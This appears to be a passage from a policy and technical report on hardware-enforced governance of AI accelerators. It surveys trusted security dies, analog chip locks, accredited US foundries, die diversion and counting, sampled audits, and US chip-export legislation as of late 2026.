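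Doing this separately for 10,000 chips would be expensive, especially with a large model. Training one model to tolerate a wide range of errors would be much cheaper, but that model might not work on a chip as badly adjusted as one using another chip's phases. An owner could combine a rough calibration with a tolerant model and accept some loss of accuracy.

### Locks for analog circuits

Engineers have tried to use calibration settings as a lock, mainly to stop foundries and counterfeiters from selling unauthorised analog chips. *Locking by Untuning* treats a chip's configuration settings as its secret key. Its example is an ADC with 194 programming bits, which fails to meet its specification if the bits are wrong. The method adds no circuits and does not reduce performance. It depends on keeping the calibration procedure secret, but Díaz Rizo, Aboushady and Stratigopoulos observe in *SyncLock*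 that attackers can sometimes devise their own.

Another weakness of analog locks is that a wrong key may be nearly good enough. In *Anti-Piracy of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits in FD-SOI*, Tlili, Sayed and colleagues simulated a 28 nm converter with a 168-bit key that sets voltages throughout the circuit. Its normal signal-to-noise ratio was 46 decibels, and its specification required 40. Most wrong keys ruined the ratio, but the best one reduced it by only 2.6 decibels, which still met the specification, although the converter did worse on a separate measure of distortion. After the team chose more sensitive transistors to lock, the best wrong key in their simulations reduced the ratio by 17.3 decibels.

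Because the circuit fails gradually as the key becomes less accurate, an attacker could change a few key bits at a time and keep the changes that help. Tlili and colleagues scramble the relationship between the key and the voltages to slow this search. They also argue that simulating an analog circuit takes too long for an attacker to try many keys. However, an owner with a real chip could test keys at full speed unless the trusted die limited the number of attempts. The attack would also be easier on an AI chip than on a radio, because neural networks can often tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a radio.

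Díaz Rizo and colleagues avoid gradual failure by locking the digital part of a radio. Their design puts a fixed error into the signal that a receiver uses to find the start of a message, and the right key cancels the error elsewhere in the circuit, so removing the key circuit leaves the error in place. In a version for AI chips, the compute die might scramble its results in a fixed way that only the trusted die could undo. But if the scrambling were linear, an owner could work it out for a 64 × 64 core by sending in 64 test vectors, which would take Mars 64 nanoseconds. The foundry could also read the scrambling from the layout.

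*MixLock*, by Leonhard, Yasin and colleagues, also protects an analog circuit through its digital section, using ordinary logic locking. A compute die locked this way could therefore be open to the attacks on logic locking.

The lock in *Range-Controlled Floating-Gate Transistors* may be the closest match to analog in-memory computing, because some in-memory chips store their weights in floating-gate transistors. The lock limits how far anyone can program the transistors without first applying a secret sequence of voltages. A trusted die could supply this sequence, which an owner would need to set the weights accurately. However, the paper proposes the lock for the calibration of ordinary analog circuits, and an untrusted foundry would make the transistors that enforce the limit.

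NEUROPULS, a European research project, comes closer to the two-die arrangement. *NEUROPULS* (2023) describes plans for a photonic AI accelerator with authentication, encrypted network data and signed results. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (2023) proposes one PUF on the photonic chip and another on its electronic chip, to bind the two together. This could help detect a substituted die, but it would not by itself stop someone from using the photonic chip with other electronics.

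None of these projects tested whether a trusted die could stop an owner from using an AI accelerator, or whether the lock would survive a hostile foundry. A useful experiment would give attackers a photonic die, its layout and the manufacturer's calibration procedure, then measure how long they took to run a neural network on it without the trusted die.

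## Who makes the trusted die and who joins the two

Every design for a trusted die relies on an honest manufacturer, and most also rely on an honest packaging firm, so someone has to decide which companies qualify. The US military has done this for its own chips since 2004, when it hired IBM as its first trusted foundry. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which then belonged to an Abu Dhabi government fund, and the military had to decide whether it could still trust the factories.

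### The US accreditation scheme

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a US military agency, runs the *Trusted Supplier Program*, which accredits companies for each stage of chipmaking, including design, mask-making, manufacture, packaging and testing. The program bases trust on an assessment of the people and processes involved. Accredited suppliers must keep a chain of custody for their chips, prevent tampering, and protect the designs from reverse engineering. US defense rules require the military to buy from one of these suppliers when it orders a chip designed for a particular military use. *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* (Chen and Shen) covers the list as it stood in 2024.

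The accredited foundries cover a wide range of processes. SkyWater's factory in Minnesota makes 90 and 130 nm chips and first reached the top category, 1A, in 2010, according to Defense and Munitions. Semiconductor Digest reports that GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, which makes 12 and 14 nm chips, is also in category 1A. A third factory, onsemi's in East Fishkill, mostly makes power and analog chips and was accredited in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

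A 12 nm trusted die could do much more than a 90 nm one. Petrie and Aarne would like the trusted die to be able to repeat the work of one Blackwell processing unit. At 90 nm, this takes a die larger than the whole accelerator. If circuit area scales with the square of the node size, a 12 nm die could do it in about 5 per cent of the accelerator's area.

The US may soon have a trusted source of leading-edge chips as well. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* that Intel has finished a defence-backed programme tied to 18A, its most advanced process at the time. If the US government trusted Intel to make AI accelerators, the governance functions could go on the main die, which would avoid the problems of joining two dies. A separate die would then matter mainly for accelerators from other foundries and for countries that have only older factories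 of their own.

DMEA accreditation would do little to help rival governments trust the die. DMEA designed it to protect US military chips, some of them classified. A foreign government can't repeat the assessment, and a factory cleared for classified work is unlikely to admit inspectors from a rival state.

The scheme also mostly serves small military orders, while AI accelerators sell in the millions. That volume is not a serious obstacle for a small companion die. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 6,000 dies of 5 mm² each, and if 5,000 of them work, a million accelerators would need only 200 wafers. An active interposer that carried an accelerator and its memory might measure 40 mm on each side, so only about a dozen would fit on the same wafer. A million accelerators would then need more than 80,000 wafers, about 400 times as many.

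### Defence packaging programmes

The US military has paid for packaging too, because most of the world's advanced packaging is done in Asia. Under the State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) programme, Intel delivered its first multi-chip prototypes to the defence contractor BAE Systems in 2023. In 2024 DARPA awarded $840 million to the Texas Institute for Electronics, at the University of Texas at Austin, for a centre where companies can build prototypes that stack dies from different sources.

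SkyWater's packaging operation in Florida is closer to what a two-die design needs. According to Defense and Munitions, the company announced that it had reached Category 1A, so one accredited company could in principle both make the trusted die and attach it. But these programmes concentrate on prototypes and military orders, and none was set up to package millions of AI accelerators.

### Diverting compute dies before assembly

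A compute die spends weeks or months without a trusted die attached, and anyone who takes it during that time can package it without one. Petrie and Aarne raise this risk for any monitoring hardware added after manufacture.

Huawei's AI chips show that diversion can happen on a large scale. In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a compute die made by TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. The dies appear to have reached Huawei through another customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that government officials estimated Huawei had obtained more than two million of them. Huawei could arrange the packaging and memory separately.

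Under a January 2025 rule, the US Commerce Department presumes that any logic die made on a 16 nm or newer process is for a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for an approved packaging firm to confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A governance scheme could ask the same firms to confirm that each package contains a trusted die.

How much an inspector could find out would depend on where the assembly takes place.

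| Assembly site | Main opportunity for diversion | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| The untrusted foundry's country | At any stage before the trusted die is attached | Trusted dies sent in and finished packages sent out |
| A commercial packager elsewhere | At the foundry, in transit, or by the packager's staff | Compute dies received, packaged and scrapped, if the packager allows audits |
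| A trusted site | At the foundry or in transit | Every compute die that arrives |

Assembling the chips in the untrusted foundry's country is the weakest arrangement. The foundry could attach trusted dies to its worst compute dies and keep the best ones. It would also receive trusted dies to study and could report some of them as broken.

A commercial packager has the necessary equipment and experience, but may not be independent of the foundry. TSMC, for example, packages many of the leading AI accelerators it makes. Location can also be a problem. When TSMC's Arizona factory produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

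Inspectors can see the most at a trusted site, but the foundry has to agree to send its dies there. A foundry outside the reach of export controls would have little reason to do so, unless its government had signed an agreement or its customers insisted.

### What counting dies could establish

Inspectors at the assembly site would try to balance a simple account:

dies made = dies packaged + dies destroyed + dies in stock + dies missing

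The hard part is finding out how many working dies the foundry made. A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 60 dies the size of an H100. If the foundry makes 20,000 wafers and reports that 65 per cent of the dies work when 70 per cent do, it can keep three working dies from each wafer, or 60,000 in total. That is six times the 10,000 chips that Petrie counts as a serious breach in the off-switch design. To limit the loss to 10,000, inspectors would have to know the true yield to within one percentage point, which is unrealistic if the foundry does the testing.

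Sending uncut wafers to the assembly site would avoid this problem. The layout fixes the number of dies on each wafer, so inspectors would only have to count wafers, and a trusted party could test the dies before cutting them apart.

The trusted party would then have to destroy the faulty dies, because many of them can still compute. The H100 die has 144 main processing units, and Nvidia sells versions with 132 or fewer switched on so it can use dies with defects. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

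SHIELD offers a model for the records. Serge Leef told AFCEA that its server enrolled each dielet when it was made and later recorded which part the dielet was bound to. A trusted die that had been enrolled but had no record of being bound would be unused, lost or stolen. Compute dies would need similar records, starting at the untrusted foundry.

Counting would still miss any wafers that the foundry made in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, random inspections of their production lines, and tracking of some of the equipment. These measures require access to the untrusted foundry, but counting wafers is much easier than proving that nobody has altered a die with 80 billion transistors. An accurate count could show that nearly every declared compute die was in a package with a trusted die, but not that the foundry had made those compute dies as designed.

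### One security die or several

Relying on one small die makes inspection easier. Its designers can publish the whole design, and at 90 nm its features are large enough to inspect with fairly ordinary electron microscopes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that Petrie's blocks of 40,000 transistors leave enough space for defences against attackers who measure the power supply or disturb its voltage. A separate die could be many times larger than these blocks at little extra cost, leaving room for such defences.

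*AuthenTree* calls reliance on a dedicated security chiplet a "single point of trust" and gives two reasons to avoid it. An attacker who compromises that chiplet compromises the whole package, and checking tens or hundreds of other chiplets could overload it. Overload is hardly a concern in a package with one compute die, but the risk of compromise applies fully, and every accelerator in the world might contain the same trusted die.

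Williams and colleagues add that a security chiplet from an untrusted factory may itself be compromised. Using a trusted foundry addresses this for those who trust the foundry. Their other objection, that a security chiplet can monitor only what the network between the dies sends it, is harder to answer. A malicious chiplet can act where the security chiplet receives no signals, and a hardware Trojan in the network can hide activity from it. They raise both objections to argue for their own interposer design, but the objections hold regardless.

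#### Audits of sampled dies

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, and imaging some or all of those in detail, to catch a compromised production run. They also want a different party to do the routine testing, and want batches sent to testing sites and customers at random so that an attacker can't steer altered devices to a particular buyer.

If 1,000 devices are compromised and inspectors image every device they sample, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised device. With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance of missing them all falls to about 1 in 22,000. But sampling gives little protection against an attacker who needs only a few compromised devices, for example to steal a model, because the chance of picking at least one of 10 is about 1 per cent.

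The imaging also has to be able to detect the change. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a foundry could weaken a random number generator without altering the layout of wires and transistors, by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. An attacker could make a trusted die's nonces predictable this way. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues detected such changes with an electron microscope, but they first had to remove the layers above the transistors. Inspection this thorough is practical for a small trusted die but would be a huge job for an accelerator.

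#### Several processors from different makers

Aarne and Petrie also consider using two security processors built to the same specification, each made by a different rival bloc. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. Older manufacturing processes make this more practical, since the US and China both have many factories that can make 65 or 90 nm chips.

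Keeping the two processors' outputs identical would take some care. For example, each processor would normally generate its own nonce, which would make the outputs differ. Instead, each could commit to a secret random number before both reveal their numbers and combine them into a shared nonce. This nonce would be unpredictable as long as at least one processor was honest.

Requiring both processors to agree also gives each bloc a veto. Either one could shut down the other's chips by building a processor that disagreed on command. Adding a third processor and deciding by majority vote would prevent this, but two governments could then overrule the third. A majority vote is also more reliable. If each processor has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, about 2 per cent of packages with two processors will lock up, compared with 0.03 per cent of packages with three.

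Both blocs also have to trust the component that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They expect duplication to raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the accelerator's cost, which they think buyers could tolerate.

Adding processors does not resolve Williams and colleagues' objection about limited information, because all of the processors receive the same traffic. If the compute die has a hidden connection to the outside, three trustworthy processors are no more likely to detect it than one.

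### Whose trust counts

A chip's owner may see a die that a regulator trusts as a backdoor. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would give hackers a target. China would presumably object even more strongly to a separate die from a foundry accredited by the US military.

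Nvidia has been more willing to help with location verification. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built software that customers can choose to install to check where their chips are. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

#### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which aims to reveal whether exported AI chips have been smuggled. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The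 representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The Chip Security Act would not require a trusted die. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic audits of the buyer's site would also qualify. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. That wording favours software and inspections over new silicon. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for periodic audits by moving chips, unless inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice.

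By November 2026, Congress was considering three chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach the measures. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, none of the three was law, and the defence bill's text was due within days.

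Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that China opposes the whole package. A sales ban gives US regulators less use for a trusted die, because chips that cannot legally be exported to China don't need a licence check for Chinese buyers. The die would still help against smuggling if smuggled chips could not work without it.

#### A die that rival states could both accept

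An international agreement would need a design that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie think governments could start from open-source security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can examine. Governments might still worry about subtle weaknesses in the design. For example, many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a US standard. The standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014.

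Aarne and Petrie suggest that both sides could instead design new components together and justify each choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. They think this could be particularly necessary for the physical defences, which are harder to verify. Governments could more easily check and adapt an existing design for the processor's logic. The two governments would still have to agree on who manufactures the chip.

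#### Verification without mutually trusted chips

A verification design put forward in 2026 avoids that question by letting each side use processors that the other does not trust. It works roughly as follows:

1. Optical splitters copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
2. Simple devices turn the copied data into hashes. Only the hashes leave the data centre, so the other government learns nothing about the contents.
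3. The other government later chooses some hashes at random. The owner has to produce the data behind them in a secure computer system on the owner's site.
4. Computers from both sides repeat some of the work and check each other's answers.

Both governments need to trust only simple parts such as splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures, which they can take apart. Part of the argument for this approach is that nuclear arms control researchers have spent about three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. A die that only checks licences might be simple enough, but a full guarantee processor almost certainly would not be.

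This approach also works with existing accelerators, so governments could install it much sooner than a new die. It looks more promising than a trusted die for verifying what happens in declared data centres, but it relies on guards or cameras to watch the equipment and cannot find hidden data centres. Unlike a trusted die, a splitter also stays behind when someone steals an accelerator, so licensing chips that may end up in unknown places still requires hardware in the package and a reliable count of compute dies.

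### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins serious work on the design. This includes 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all the leading designs and, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. If work began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. The older chips would remain useful for longer if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly than Epoch's figures imply.

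Ansari's assessment of 20 governance mechanisms gives a similar range, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment. These figures come from earlier work led by Aarne, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Software-based location checks rank one level higher. Ansari calls remote disablement "speculative" because many countries would refuse to let another government switch off their chips.

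A separate trusted die could save some time because one design could serve several accelerators, and its makers could improve it without changing the compute die, as long as the link between the two dies stayed the same. But the accelerator's designers would still have to provide that link, redesign the package, and make the compute die depend on the trusted die, so the savings would probably come mostly in later generations.

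Ansari warns that governments may not have that long. Hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and China is working to end its reliance on them. A trusted die can sit beside a compute die from any foundry, but a government that no longer needs foreign chips has less reason to accept the trusted die.

Accelerators already in use would not have trusted dies. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by inspections and a recall of some chips to add flexHEG hardware. A recall could add a monitor to the server or its network connection, but putting a trusted die inside a finished package would usually mean replacing the accelerator.
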